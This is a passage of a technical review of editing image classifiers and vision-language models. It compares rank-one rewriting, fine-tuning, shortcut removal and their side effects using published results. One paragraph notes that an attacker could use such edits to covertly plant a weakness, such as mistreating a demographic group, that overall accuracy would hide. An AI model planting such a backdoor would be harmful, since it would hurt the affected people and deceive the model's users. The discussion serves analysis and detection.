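| None | – | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
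| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Edit, last layer | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Editing the chosen layers reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 1.5, but only by lowering accuracy on images with patches from 87.5% to 62.5%. Accuracy on images without patches stayed near 61%. Since the patches appear only beside benign lesions, the edited classifier misclassifies 37.5% of those lesions as malignant, up from 12.5%.

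A successful removal should produce a drop like this. The patches helped the classifier reach the original 87.5%, and without that help it should do about as well as it does on other benign lesions. Anders and colleagues point out that unlearning a shortcut should lower measured accuracy, which makes success hard to distinguish from general damage to the network. Here accuracy on images without patches held steady at 61%, which is evidence against such damage. This is the main advantage over A-ClArC, which lowered that figure to 54.5%.

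The figures could also have arisen if the edit taught the network to treat a patch as mild evidence of cancer, enough to offset its old association with benign lesions on average. The two accuracies would then match although the patch still affected individual predictions. For example, if adding a patch to 100 lesions turned ten correct predictions into errors and ten errors into correct predictions, the accuracy gap would be zero even though 20 predictions had changed. The procedure also stops editing once the gap is small enough, so a small gap is partly a result of how it selects the final network.

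A stricter test would compare each photograph with its own cleansed copy and count the changed predictions. It would also control for differences between the lesions themselves. Lesions photographed with patches may be easier or harder to classify than others for unrelated reasons, so a classifier that ignored patches completely could still have a gap between the two groups.

The medical worry is that a patch will lead the classifier to label a malignant lesion benign, and the reported accuracies do not separate out malignant lesions with patches. One could paste patches onto photographs of malignant lesions and count how many the classifier labels benign before and after the edit. If the edit made this mistake rarer, the extra false alarms on benign lesions might be acceptable. Overall accuracy rose by one point after the edit, which would fit with better detection of malignant lesions,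 but Yang and colleagues do not break the figure down by class.

The edit also left the classifier as poor as before at recognising benign lesions without patches. Matching the layer's response to a cleansed image can only move accuracy on patched images to the level the network already reaches on clean ones. To exceed 61%, the network would have to learn more about the lesions themselves.

Removing a shortcut raised a bird classifier's accuracy where it had been weakest. The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and a network trained on it tends to rely on the background. Researchers therefore report accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network classifies worst. For a ResNet-34, editing the chosen layers with ten cleansed images raised this accuracy from 62.90% to 69.18%, while overall accuracy hardly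 changed. Fine-tuning reached 63.12%, and Group DRO, which gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest error, reached 63.60%.

Retraining can still do better than the edit. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, a training penalty combined with Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from the same 62.90% to 73.82%, and overall accuracy from 87.70% to 90.52%.

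## What else changes in the edited classifier?

Many of these repairs barely changed overall accuracy, but an edit can still make the classifier worse on particular kinds of images. After the snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues checked ImageNet's other pictures of snow, where they most expected harm.

### Other pictures with snow

VGG16 correctly classified three fewer of the 246 test images with detectable snow after the edit than before it. Santurkar and colleagues concluded that the edit did not disproportionately affect images with snow.

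Three images are too few to estimate precisely how often the edit breaks predictions. If it broke three and corrected none, the true rate of breakage could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25% to 3.5%. The upper figure would be 14 times the loss of overall accuracy allowed in the paper's synthetic tests.

The 246 images are also unusually easy. VGG16 classifies 73.7% of all ImageNet test images correctly but 92% of these, probably because snow narrows the choice to a few classes such as skis, dogsleds and snowplows. When the correct class scores far above the others, an edit can remove a lot of the evidence for it without changing the prediction. The damage would then appear only in harder pictures, such as skis half buried in a drift.

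Yang, Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of ImageNet's test set in general. Most of its images lie far from the point where the network's prediction would change, so they are a poor test of locality. In their work on vision transformers, they instead used 2,071 images that were ambiguous for the unedited network, drawn from ImageNet and from two collections that include artwork and sketches. A simpler check for the snow edit is to compare the correct class's score before and after the edit on all 246 images. A general fall in those scores would show that evidence for the correct class had been lost, even on images where the predicted label did not change.

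### Real iPods and false teapots

The repair of CLIP could also make it worse at recognizing real iPods. Some photographs of them presumably show the product's name, and an edit that makes CLIP treat the word as a blank removes that clue. Santurkar and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary iPod pictures as well as on the whole test set. Editing did not substantially reduce either, but global fine-tuning significantly reduced accuracy on the iPod pictures. They published these results as a chart, and the class has only 50 test images, so each image changes its accuracy by two percentage points.

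Global fine-tuning also connected the word "iPod" with teapots, but the vase is the only one of the six photographs wrongly classified as a teapot. Counting "teapot" predictions across the whole test set before and after fine-tuning would show how widely the association affects the classifier's predictions.

The usual training loss for classifiers probably explains both side effects. It converts the class scores into probabilities and pushes each score up or down in proportion to its error. Suppose CLIP gives the labelled teapot a 90% probability of being an iPod and a 5% probability of being a teapot. The loss then pushes the teapot score up with a strength of 0.95, the iPod score down with a strength of 0.90, and all the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.05. Almost all of the pressure falls on the teapot and iPod classes, where the damage appeared. The editing calculation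 doesn't use class scores, so it applies no such pressure.

### What an average conceals

The synthetic tests allow an edit to lower accuracy by up to 0.25 points, or 125 predictions. VGG16 correctly classifies only about 37 of the 50 test images in an average ImageNet class, so an edit could make it misclassify every image in three such classes, losing about 111 correct predictions, and still pass.

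Repairs of planted shortcuts provide real examples. Yang and colleagues planted a logo in one ImageNet class, and the table compares overall accuracy with accuracy on that class's pictures without the logo, both in percent.

| Repair | Cleansed images | Overall accuracy | Affected class, no logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.04 | 81.25 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 68.01 | 64.58 |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 66.84 | 8.32 |
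| A-ClArC | 20 | 67.01 | 75.66 |
| Edit, last layer | 1 | 67.64 | 81.25 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 1 | 67.50 | 81.66 |
| Edit, chosen layers | 20 | 68.94 | 81.25 |

Fine-tuning lowered overall accuracy by one point and accuracy on the affected class by almost 17. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on that class to nearly zero. Because the class is one of a thousand, that drop accounts for only 0.07 points of P-ClArC's overall loss of 2.2, so most of the loss must have come from other classes.

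The single-pair edits show the opposite pattern. They left the affected class intact, but overall accuracy fell by about 1.5 points, or 700 to 800 predictions on a test set of 50,000. Those losses must be in classes unrelated to the logo, but the table doesn't list them. A single-pair edit for a different logo lowered overall accuracy by 2.95 points. Yang and colleagues had set a limit on accuracy loss of seven points for these repairs and five for the skin-lesion classifier. On ImageNet, seven points would be 3,500 images, as many as there are in 70 complete classes.

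Comparing accuracy class by class before and after the edit would expose losses of this kind. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) makes this comparison for an ImageNet ResNet-50 deliberately edited to be worse at recognising chain-link fences. Only that class's accuracy fell significantly. With a thousand classes of 50 images each, a few will lose several points by chance, so an engineer should retest any class that seems to have got worse on new images.

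Average accuracy is still a good way to detect severe damage. *Editable Neural Networks* (2020) describes changing single predictions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by gradient descent on all the weights, usually in three or four steps. Correcting one prediction raised test error by 3.8 points, or about 380 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Training the network in advance for such corrections reduced the rise to 1.44 points without making the unedited network less accurate, although training took about 2.5 times as long. A stricter version of this training reduced the rise to 0.65 points but increased the error rate before any edits from 6.3% to 7.19%.

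### Blurred, corrupted and redrawn pictures

Editing may also make a classifier worse on pictures unlike those in the standard test set. Brown and colleagues tested this on VGG16, a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a large version of CLIP. For the ImageNet classifiers, they used the snow task and 136 synthetic tasks, which combined 17 concepts with eight textures from the 2021 study. They adapted CLIP to three tasks it did badly: reading handwritten digits, reading house numbers and estimating distances in driving scenes.

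Their test images came from three altered or difficult versions of ImageNet. One contains photographs with blur, noise and similar corruptions, another has paintings and drawings of the same classes, and the last has photographs that a group of ResNet-50s had misclassified. They also applied 19 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the test pictures for each synthetic edit.

Brown and colleagues define two penalties, and a negative value for either means that the edited network is less robust:

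- The original-task penalty concerns the classifier's general ability. For the snow edit, it would involve blurred photographs from all thousand classes.
- The editing-task penalty concerns the repair itself. Here the test would be blurred photographs of vehicles on snow.

An edit might, for example, leave the classifier's predictions on blurred pictures of dogs unchanged but stop working whenever the snow is out of focus.

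Both penalties were negative for every editing method Brown and colleagues tried. Rewriting had a smaller original-task penalty than fine-tuning the full network. They suggest that changing less of the network preserves more of its robustness. But the number of weights allowed to change cannot be the whole explanation, because the choice of layer also mattered. Fine-tuning one layer of CLIP preserved more accuracy on corrupted and redrawn images than fine-tuning the whole network for some layers, and less for others.

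Some of the loss in accuracy on corrupted images may reflect a general loss of accuracy. An edit that makes a classifier worse on clear photographs will usually make it worse on blurred ones too, and Brown and colleagues found that the two accuracies tended to fall together. Among the CLIP models, however, fine-tuning a single layer sometimes gave higher accuracy on corrupted images than the accuracy on clear ones would predict.

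They also acknowledge a flaw in the test, which is that the corrupted images derive from the ImageNet test set, the same source as the pictures used for the synthetic edits. The overlap averaged 0.215% of the test set and reached 1.04%, or about 520 images, for the concept "person". If anything, editing with those pictures should improve a network's results on their corrupted versions, so the overlap is unlikely to have produced the loss.

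### Does the edit need the key statistics?

Brown and colleagues' direct low-rank editing, which does without the key statistics matrix C, replaces W with

W′ = W + UVᵀ

where U and V are narrow matrices, or single columns for a rank-one edit. Gradient descent finds both, whereas rewriting derives V from C and the concept's key.

In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a rank-one edit of this kind has 1,024 adjustable numbers, twice as many as rewriting has. The engineer doesn't have to calculate C or its inverse, which can take a lot of computation in a large network where C may have 4,096 rows and columns.

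This simpler method was competitive with rewriting at making the intended change, so Brown and colleagues credit the rank limit with much of rewriting's effectiveness. Their result is evidence against the account of a layer as an associative memory, in which C is essential.

The two studies tested different things, which weakens the challenge. In the synthetic tasks of 2021, all the exemplars came from one class, and the important result was improvement on other classes. Brown and colleagues trained on pictures from every class in the test, usually ten per class, and they say this makes their task easier. They did not test direct low-rank editing on classes absent from the exemplars, where a learned direction would be most likely to fit something peculiar to the training classes. They also kept the cases that Santurkar and colleagues had removed, in which the altered concept is essential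 to the class.

A difference in the code may have handicapped rewriting as well. Brown and colleagues subtracted the average key before computing C, which the original method does not do. If μ is the average of N stored keys, then C = C₀ + Nμμᵀ, where C₀ describes how the keys vary around their average. For one row δ of the weight change, the total squared change in the layer's output is

δᵀCδ = δᵀC₀δ + N(μᵀδ)²

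Subtracting the average removes the last term, which penalizes shifts in the layer's average output. Without that penalty, the edit is less constrained to avoid features that nearly every image patch shares.

Brown and colleagues doubt this matters much, because nearby normalisation steps should keep the averages small. I find that unconvincing for VGG16, where a ReLU between the normalisation and the edited weights sets negative entries to zero, so the average key can be large. If the 512 entries were independent and followed a standard bell curve around zero before the ReLU, the original matrix would penalise changes along the average key about 240 times as heavily as the centred one. Real entries are not independent, but the example suggests the comparison needs repeating with the original matrix.

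Both methods were also sensitive to their random starting values. Brown and colleagues ran each edit about ten times and kept the version with the best accuracy on the task's validation pictures. They reported success on those same pictures. An engineer with one exemplar and no validation pictures would not know which version to keep.

Direct low-rank editing was weak on corrupted images in both VGG16 and the vision transformer, so the key statistics may help when images are poor, even if they aren't needed when images are clear. One could settle this by making both kinds of edit from a single class, with the original version of C, and comparing how much each improves other classes and damages unrelated ones.

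### Blending the old and new weights

An engineer who finds that an edit does too much can apply only part of it. The blended weights are

(1 − α)W + αW′

where α runs from 0, the original network, to 1, the fully edited one. Since W′ is the old matrix plus a change, this is the same as multiplying the change by α. One edit thus provides a whole range of networks without any further optimisation.

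Blending weakens wanted and unwanted effects alike within the edited layer. But a picture's label changes only when one class's score overtakes another's, and this can happen at different values of α for different pictures.

Suppose the network scores a picture of a scooter one point higher as "snowmobile" than as "motor scooter", and the full edit shifts this difference by 2.5 points toward "motor scooter". The label becomes correct once α, the fraction of the edit applied, passes 0.4. Suppose also that in another picture the correct label, "ski", leads its nearest rival by four points, and the full edit reduces this lead by five. That label becomes wrong only when α passes 0.8. With α at 0.6, the network labels both pictures correctly, while the full edit gets the second one wrong. The example assumes that scores change in proportion to α, which may not hold because the steps after the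 edited layer are nonlinear.

Brown and colleagues plotted VGG16's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy on the snow photographs as α increased, with a separate curve for each edited layer. They did this for direct rank-one editing and for the method that adjusts all the weights of one layer to match its output for the original picture. Snow accuracy generally rose while ImageNet accuracy fell. The curves bulged above the straight line between their ends, so an engineer who accepts half of the full gain on snow loses at most half as much ImageNet accuracy as the full gain would require.

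Brown and colleagues note that the steady rise and fall can be proved in one special case, when the edit changes only the final layer. The usual training loss is then a convex function of the weights, so it never rises along a straight line towards its lowest point. Moving from W to W′, the loss on the edited task therefore falls all the way if W′ minimises it, and the loss on the original task rises all the way if W minimises it. Loss and accuracy usually move together but are not the same, and no such guarantee exists for earlier layers.

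The pattern can also fail when training moves the weights far. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which the optimiser Adam reliably broke the pattern, and they used a different optimiser themselves. Santurkar and colleagues ran Adam for 20,000 steps, so an engineer should check the curve before relying on the pattern for an edit made by the 2021 method. Choosing α also requires test pictures for both the new task and the old one.

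In CLIP, fine-tuning the whole network and blending gave a better trade-off with ImageNet accuracy than fine-tuning any single layer for handwritten digits and house numbers. Fine-tuning a single late layer did better for distance estimation. Accuracy on redrawn images generally fell as α increased in all three tasks, so a smaller α protects robustness as well as ordinary accuracy.

### When the concept belongs to the class

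No choice of α helps if a class really depends on the edited concept. Santurkar and colleagues state this as a limitation of their snow edit. The edit suits a system that must recognise vehicles in any weather, but it may be wrong if some classes cannot be recognised without snow, so the person making the edit has to decide whether it is appropriate.

Accuracy measurements can show that a classifier depends on the background, but judging whether that dependence is legitimate requires knowing what the labels mean. If accuracy on skis falls when grass replaces the snow, the classifier uses snow to recognise skis. Accuracy on croquet balls also falls when their grass is removed, even though a croquet ball is the same object on any surface. Snowplows are harder to judge. Snow is not part of the definition, since a snowplow on a dry road is still a snowplow, but a classifier that ignored snow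 would probably miss many snowplows in winter.

Changing the statistics can protect a class to some extent. Santurkar and colleagues counted every test image equally in C, but an engineer could count the ski pictures several times over, which would penalize changes to their outputs more heavily. In the earlier example with two stored keys, the rare key received 80% of the edit when C counted it once. Counting it 16 times would reduce its share to 20%, but the common key's share would rise from 20% to 80%. The protection fails altogether if the snow around skis and the snow on roads have the same key.

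Santurkar and colleagues also warn that an attacker could use direct control over prediction rules to add a weakness to a classifier, for instance by changing how it treats people from a particular demographic group. Measuring overall accuracy would be a poor way to detect such an edit. If the targeted concept appeared in 100 of 50,000 test images, the edited classifier could misclassify all 100 and lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Anyone with the original weights can subtract them from the edited ones and find a suspiciously simple rank-one difference, but a user who has downloaded only the edited network cannot.

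### Several edits to one classifier

A deployed classifier would probably need more than one repair, but researchers do not seem to have measured how a series of different concept edits interact in one image classifier. Yang and colleagues make several weight changes in a row, all to remove the same cue. They cite only work on a language model for repeated editing, and leave extending their own method to future research. Yang, Huang and colleagues make only one edit at a time in their main tests.

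Algebraically, a later edit to a layer can partly undo an earlier one. Suppose an engineer edits a linear layer so that snow gives the road value, then edits it again so that mud does too. If the snow key receives 30% of the mud edit, the output for snow moves away from the road value by 30% of the distance the output for mud moved to reach it.

The engineer can avoid this by making both edits together. With the new keys as the columns of K∗ and the desired values as the columns of V∗, the update is

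W′ = W + (V∗ − WK∗)(K∗ᵀC⁻¹K∗)⁻¹(C⁻¹K∗)ᵀ

This change has rank two and satisfies both requirements exactly, unless one key is a multiple of the other. A layer whose keys have 512 entries can satisfy at most 512 independent requirements in this way, and side effects would probably become unacceptable well before that. Changing an early layer also alters the keys that reach every later layer, so an edit already made in a later layer may no longer match the concept it was meant for.

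The closest measurements on classifiers come from *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications* (2023), which concerns networks that classify the items in a graph, such as research papers linked by citations, rather than images. On one citation graph, accuracy fell by 0.64% after a single edit with a method designed to limit side effects, but by up to 20% when the researchers corrected errors one after another. Accuracy fell further with the two older methods in the comparison.

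Sequential editing worked better on CLIP's text network. *ReFACT* (2023) made up to 90 edits in a row with only a slight drop in performance, although it tested the edited text vectors by generating images from them, not by classification. Individual edits could still fade, and one that made "carnation" produce foxgloves had weakened after 20 edits.

There is more evidence on vision-language models, which are language models that answer questions about pictures. These are language-model results, and most of the edits concern facts or answers rather than visual concepts:

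- In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), performance had dropped sharply by 50 edits, and two methods that repeatedly fine-tuned the last language layer fell to nearly zero at 250.
- On a medical model, *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) found that 50 edits often gave results close to those of a single edit, with clearer damage at 200.
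- Over a sequence of more than 5,000 edits in *ReasonEdit* (2026), methods that change the weights deteriorated badly, while methods that store corrections outside the weights held up better.

The study of cultural knowledge also distinguished two kinds of failure. With methods that fine-tune weights, recent edits worked much better than early ones, so the model was forgetting the early edits. Another method did equally badly on both, which suggests that the accumulated edits were interfering with one another. Some methods appeared stable only because they left unrelated answers unchanged, while their edits worked less and less often. Anyone testing a series of edits on VGG16 would therefore need to recheck overall accuracy and every earlier edit after each new one.

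Image classifiers can also store corrections separately. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (2025) describes a system that keeps a typical feature vector, or prototype, for each class and assigns each picture to the class with the nearest prototype. Users correct mistakes by supplying labelled pictures, which update the prototypes. On a collection of food photographs, one labelled picture per class corrected 51.1% of the errors, and only 0.018% of previously corrected pictures became wrong again. However, each correction applies to a particular class, so teaching the system to recognise one dish on an unusual plate would not teach it to ignore that plate under other dishes.

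## Do such rewrites work in vision transformers?

The snow edit relied on each vector in a convolutional network describing one region of the photograph, which lets an engineer pick out the vectors that describe snow. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, whose vectors are less closely tied to regions. Researchers can correct errors in these networks too, but the methods they have tested most start from a correct label or a class average, not from a marked patch of snow.

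### Where a concept sits in a transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector. ViT-B/16, a common version, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches, the same as the number of positions in VGG16's last convolutional layers. It adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. All 197 vectors then pass through 12 blocks.

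Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. In the attention layer, every position collects information from all the others, giving more weight to some than to others. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately, using the same weights everywhere:

FFN(z) = W₂ GELU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is the vector at one position, and GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU. After the last block, the network computes the class scores from the class token alone.

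A layer can still be described as a memory, where the key is the output of GELU and W₂ maps it to a value. Meng and colleagues edited the same kind of matrix in GPT-2 XL, so the algebra of the rank-one update is the same.

Choosing the key is harder in a transformer than in VGG16. A key in VGG16's last convolutional layer depends on a square of the image at most 164 pixels wide, but a transformer's attention can draw on the whole photograph from the first block onwards. Snow pasted on the road may therefore alter the vectors for the van, the sky and the class token.

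The last block's feed-forward layer processes each position separately, and no later layer reads the patches. Changing how that layer responds to a patch of snow therefore cannot affect the label unless the class token's key resembles the snow key. An edit there has to act on the class token, which combines information about the van, the street and the snow. An edit in an earlier block can act on the snow patches, but it affects the label only through later attention layers.

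Yang, Huang and colleagues tried a version of Meng and colleagues' rank-one method on the last feed-forward layer of ViT-B/16. They used gradient descent to find the output the layer should produce for a misclassified image, then solved a constrained least-squares problem to get the new weights. They concluded that the method showed limited promise in vision transformers because it was designed for language models. In a sentence about the Space Needle, the key (the layer input used for the edit) is taken from the end of the name, but a photograph has no equivalent position.

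The target came from a label, so this did not test a concept-level rewrite. Brown and colleagues did apply rewriting to a vision transformer, using exemplars from every class in the test, and found that it made the network less robust.

### Learning which weights to change

Yang, Huang and colleagues propose a method that starts from one misclassified image and its correct label and does not require a named concept. A second network selects the weights to edit, and ordinary gradient steps update them.

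To narrow the choice of layers, the researchers collected 100 photographs of volleyballs that ViT-B/16 had labelled "basketball". They fine-tuned either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers in three consecutive blocks at a time, from blocks 1–3 to blocks 10–12. Changing the attention layers damaged unrelated predictions. Changing the feed-forward layers in blocks 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting other volleyball images and leaving predictions for other images unchanged. These blocks are near the end of the network but not the last, whereas edits to VGG16 had kept improving with depth. However, the choice of layers for all later experiments rested on this one kind of error, which is also one of the 18 groups in the final benchmark.

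The second network switches rows and columns of the six weight matrices in those blocks on or off, about 18,000 in total. The researchers trained it on pairs of pictures:

1. Take an ordinary photograph and paste a patch from an unrelated one onto it. The patch measures between 48 and 128 pixels on each side.
2. Let the second network choose which weights may change.
3. Take five gradient steps on those weights, so that the classifier's probabilities for the pasted picture move towards its probabilities for the original.
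4. Adjust the second network so that such steps work better and use fewer weights.

These pairs resemble exemplars, but the patch shows something arbitrary, and the target is the classifier's final output instead of the output of one layer. The pairs also serve only to teach the second network where to edit. Training that network took about nine hours on one graphics card.

To make an actual correction, the user supplies the volleyball photograph and its label, and the method fine-tunes the chosen weights for at most 100 steps. A threshold controls how many weights can change, which ranged from 0.83% to 12.4% of all the classifier's weights in the reported tests. The smallest share is about 700,000 weights, compared with the 512 free numbers in a rank-one edit to VGG16.

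### What counts as a neighbour

The benchmark has 2,354 photographs from Flickr and 1,952 generated images. To find the photographs, Yang, Huang and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 with a stronger classifier and kept the images on which the two disagreed most. They sorted these photographs into 16 groups by correct label and wrong label, such as ambulances labelled "minibus". Several groups look like errors caused by context, with bananas labelled "grocery store", umbrellas labelled "restaurant" and balloons labelled "toyshop".

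For each edit, the researchers measured accuracy on the other images in the group (generalisation) and on the 2,071 ambiguous images described earlier (locality). Most methods corrected the edited image nearly 100% of the time. The researchers plotted generalisation against locality without giving the values. At a given level of locality, their method corrected more of the other images in the group than the alternatives did. Low-rank fine-tuning of the attention layers preserved unrelated predictions but generalised poorly.

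The choice of weights mattered mainly when few could change. Weights chosen at random worked about as well as those chosen with a standard penalty that favours changing few weights, but they did clearly worse than those the second network chose when less than 1.65% of the classifier could change. The second network also tended to choose more similar weights for images with the same error than for images with different errors. Using two or three images from a group, rather than one, improved the edit.

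Within each Flickr group, every neighbour has the same correct label and the same wrong prediction. An edit that relabelled every basketball as a volleyball would therefore score 100% for generalisation in the volleyball group, whose images the model mistakes for basketballs. The locality test might also miss the damage, because its 2,071 images cover a thousand classes, or about two images per class. Testing each edit on images of real basketballs would show whether the model still labels them correctly.

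The generated images come closer to testing a concept-level rule. One group has oil paintings of 22 classes, and the other has objects from 32 classes under stage lighting, so an edit made from a painted stingray must also help with a painted bullfrog. The label alone gives no direct reason for the correction to carry over. Two older methods that train a network to produce the weight changes generalised poorly. Yang, Huang and colleagues also report the best trade-off on these images, although averages over a group do not separate transfer between classes from transfer within one.

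### Subtracting snow

Kim and Do work with averages instead of single errors. Their class vector for a class c is the change that training makes to the network's average representation of that class:

κ_c = average of f(x; θ_trained) − average of f(x; θ_start)

Both averages run over pictures of class c, and f(x; θ) is the vector from which the network computes its class scores. For the snow test, the starting point was an untrained network. The edit combines two such vectors:

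z_edit = λ(κ_snow+c − κ_c)

The first vector comes from pictures of the object in snow, and the second from pictures of it without snow. With λ = −1, adding z_edit subtracts the difference between the two vectors.

An untrained network probably gives almost the same vector for a bus in snow and a bus on a dry road. If so, its averages cancel in the formula, and z_edit is the trained network's average for clean buses minus its average for snowy ones.

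An engineer can apply this shift in two ways. The first is at run time, when the network computes its vector for a picture, adds z_edit and then computes the class scores. To protect other classes, Kim and Do add the shift only if the picture's vector is similar enough to the average vector for the class they want to edit. This method needs no training, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the program must keep doing the comparison and the addition.

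The alternative is to write the shift into the weights, so that the edited network runs like any other. Kim and Do trained the feed-forward layer and normalisation of the last block until reference pictures produced the shifted vectors. In ViT-B/32, which uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels, this training adjusted 4.7 million weights and took 1.2 seconds.

They tested both versions on the snow photographs from 2021, using three CLIP image networks, of which ViT-L/14 is the largest. The table gives the average accuracy (in percent) over the seven vehicle classes and the standard deviation between classes.

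| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.2 ± 24.6 | 53.4 ± 29.9 | 60.2 ± 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 55.8 ± 48.4 | 55.8 ± 48.5 | 75.3 ± 15.5 |
| Random shift, written into weights | 26.2 ± 23.0 | 16.2 ± 22.7 | 49.7 ± 26.1 |
| Direct matching of representations | 72.0 ± 22.8 | 73.9 ± 23.5 | 74.6 ± 16.4 |
| Snow subtracted at run time | 69.7 ± 2.6 | 72.2 ± 3.8 | 71.3 ± 3.2 |
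| Snow subtracted in the weights | 72.7 ± 21.4 | 76.2 ± 21.2 | 78.3 ± 16.9 |

The weight version raised accuracy by 18 to 23 points over the unedited networks. A random shift of the same size lowered accuracy, so the direction of the shift matters. Reversing the sign of λ also lowered accuracy, as expected if the vector represents snow.

The weight version's lead over direct matching is much smaller, at 0.7, 2.3 and 3.7 points. Kim and Do describe the collection as 20 photographs in each of seven classes and set aside five per class as references. That would leave 105 for testing, so the leads amount to about one, two and four photographs. The weight version leads in all three networks, but they were tested on the same photographs, so the three results are not independent.

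The standard deviations measure how much accuracy varies between classes and are not margins of error. With an average of 55.8%, a deviation of 48 points is close to the largest possible, so the fine-tuned network must have classified images from some classes almost perfectly and images from others almost never correctly. The deviations of 3 to 4 points for the run-time version are puzzling, because they would mean that one simple shift brought seven very unequal classes to nearly the same accuracy. They may measure something else, such as variation between runs.

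The number of reference images is also uncertain. The main text gives five per class for the weight version, plus four external pictures, but a settings table in the appendix lists six images and one reference. Fine-tuning caught up when more than about 35% of the photographs, or seven per class, were available.

### Is the network ignoring snow or learning the class?

The two best methods may score alike because they do nearly the same thing. In Kim and Do's published procedure for the weight version, training moves all the reference pictures of a class towards a single target, their average vector plus z_edit. For snowy buses, this target is the average minus the effect of snow, which is roughly the average for clean buses. Direct matching also pulls pictures towards the representation of their class.

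Kim and Do attribute direct matching to Santurkar and colleagues, but their 2021 edit paired vectors position by position, limited the change to rank one and used the statistics of the keys. The comparison in the table therefore doesn't show how that edit would perform in a transformer.

A second experiment supports the suspicion that the weight version teaches the model classes. Kim and Do reused the images of objects with "iPod" written on them, rotating, cropping and recolouring them to make 15 images for each of six classes. They used four reference images for the weight version. Accuracies are in percent.

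| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, no writing | 75.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Unedited, with writing | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned on labels | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| Direct matching | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Word subtracted at run time | 88.9 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Word subtracted in the weights | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

In ViT-B/16, the edited network was more accurate on objects with writing than the unedited network was on objects without it (75%). Ignoring the word perfectly would only have brought accuracy back to that level. Unless the pictures without writing were harder for some other reason, the edit must also have added evidence for the objects' own classes.

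No method did best in every model. Fine-tuning did best in ViT-L/14 and worst in ViT-B/32, where it lowered accuracy by ten points. Out of 90 images, the weight version's lead over direct matching is about one image for ViT-B/16, seven for ViT-B/32 and five for ViT-L/14. Even a lead of seven is weak evidence, because all the images are variations on a few photographs.

Neither set of results includes accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, so the side effects there are unknown. However, Kim and Do prove, under certain assumptions, that one class's vector is nearly perpendicular to the representations of other classes. They also used class vectors to make ViT-B/16 forget one kind of traffic sign at a time. Accuracy on the forgotten sign fell to zero, while accuracy on the others fell only from 99.2% to 98.6% with the run-time version.

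That guarantee doesn't extend to snow. The proof assumes that all pictures of a class have almost the same representation. A bus in snow and a bus on a dry road would then be represented almost identically, so the snow vector would be close to zero. A shift that removes snow could also affect skis and other snowy classes unless the run-time check blocks it.

Editing the final layer avoids the question of position, because only the class token reaches that layer. In Ropinski and Kranz's tests of language-model agents, vision transformers were no harder to edit this way than convolutional networks. On the four tasks that used both ViT-B/16 and ResNet-18 with standard training, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.69 on the transformer and 0.60 on the ResNet, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.64 and 0.60. But these edits only move images from one class to another, so they don't provide a rule that covers every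 class.

### Correcting answers about pictures

Since 2025, much of the research on editing has moved to vision-language models. These typically feed the output of an image network, often a vision transformer, through a small connecting layer into a language model. The user supplies a picture, a question and the right answer, and the edit should make the model give that answer.

A vision-language model offers more places to edit. In *DualEdit*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors for text and for image patches matter most at different depths of the language model. When they edited the text vectors, the model gave the corrected answer about 98% of the time but kept only 71% to 80% of its answers to unrelated questions about pictures. Editing the image vectors produced the corrected answer about 96% of the time, preserved 76% to 78% of those unrelated answers, and left answers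 to text-only questions unchanged. *DualEdit* therefore edits each type of vector at its own depth and adds a gate that applies the edit only to inputs similar to the corrected one.

A corrected answer often fails to carry over to other pictures. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* covers single edits that teach a model to name things such as the nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, and tests them on a different picture of the same kind of object. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning the connecting layer corrected the answers for 98.7% of the original pictures but only 22.6% of the new ones. Fine-tuning the last language layer corrected 70.3% of the new ones. A method that stores corrections and applies them only to very similar inputs corrected 6.4%, although it preserved 99.2% of unrelated answers about pictures.

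These edits concern a concept that is itself the answer. The snow edit differs because snow is never the answer, and the edit should change the labels of buses, scooters and fire engines in different ways.

### Tests that would suit a concept

A medical benchmark from July 2026 has tests that come closer. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* uses 16,276 questions about scans and sorts the effects of an edit into ten tests. It also counts repairs and damage separately:

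- Fix rate: of the answers that were wrong before the edit, the share that became right.
- Flip rate: of the answers that were right before the edit, the share that became wrong.

The score from 2021, by contrast, gave only the net effect of the two.

The next table gives results for five of the tests after single edits. Each entry is a range over four medical models, in percent, and higher is better. LoRA trains small low-rank changes to many layers. BalancEdit stores edited weights separately and uses them only for inputs close to a stored correction.

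| Test | Measure | LoRA | BalancEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finding in other patients | Errors fixed | 88–100 | 73–82 |
| Same question, unrelated images | Right answers kept | 40–65 | 59–66 |
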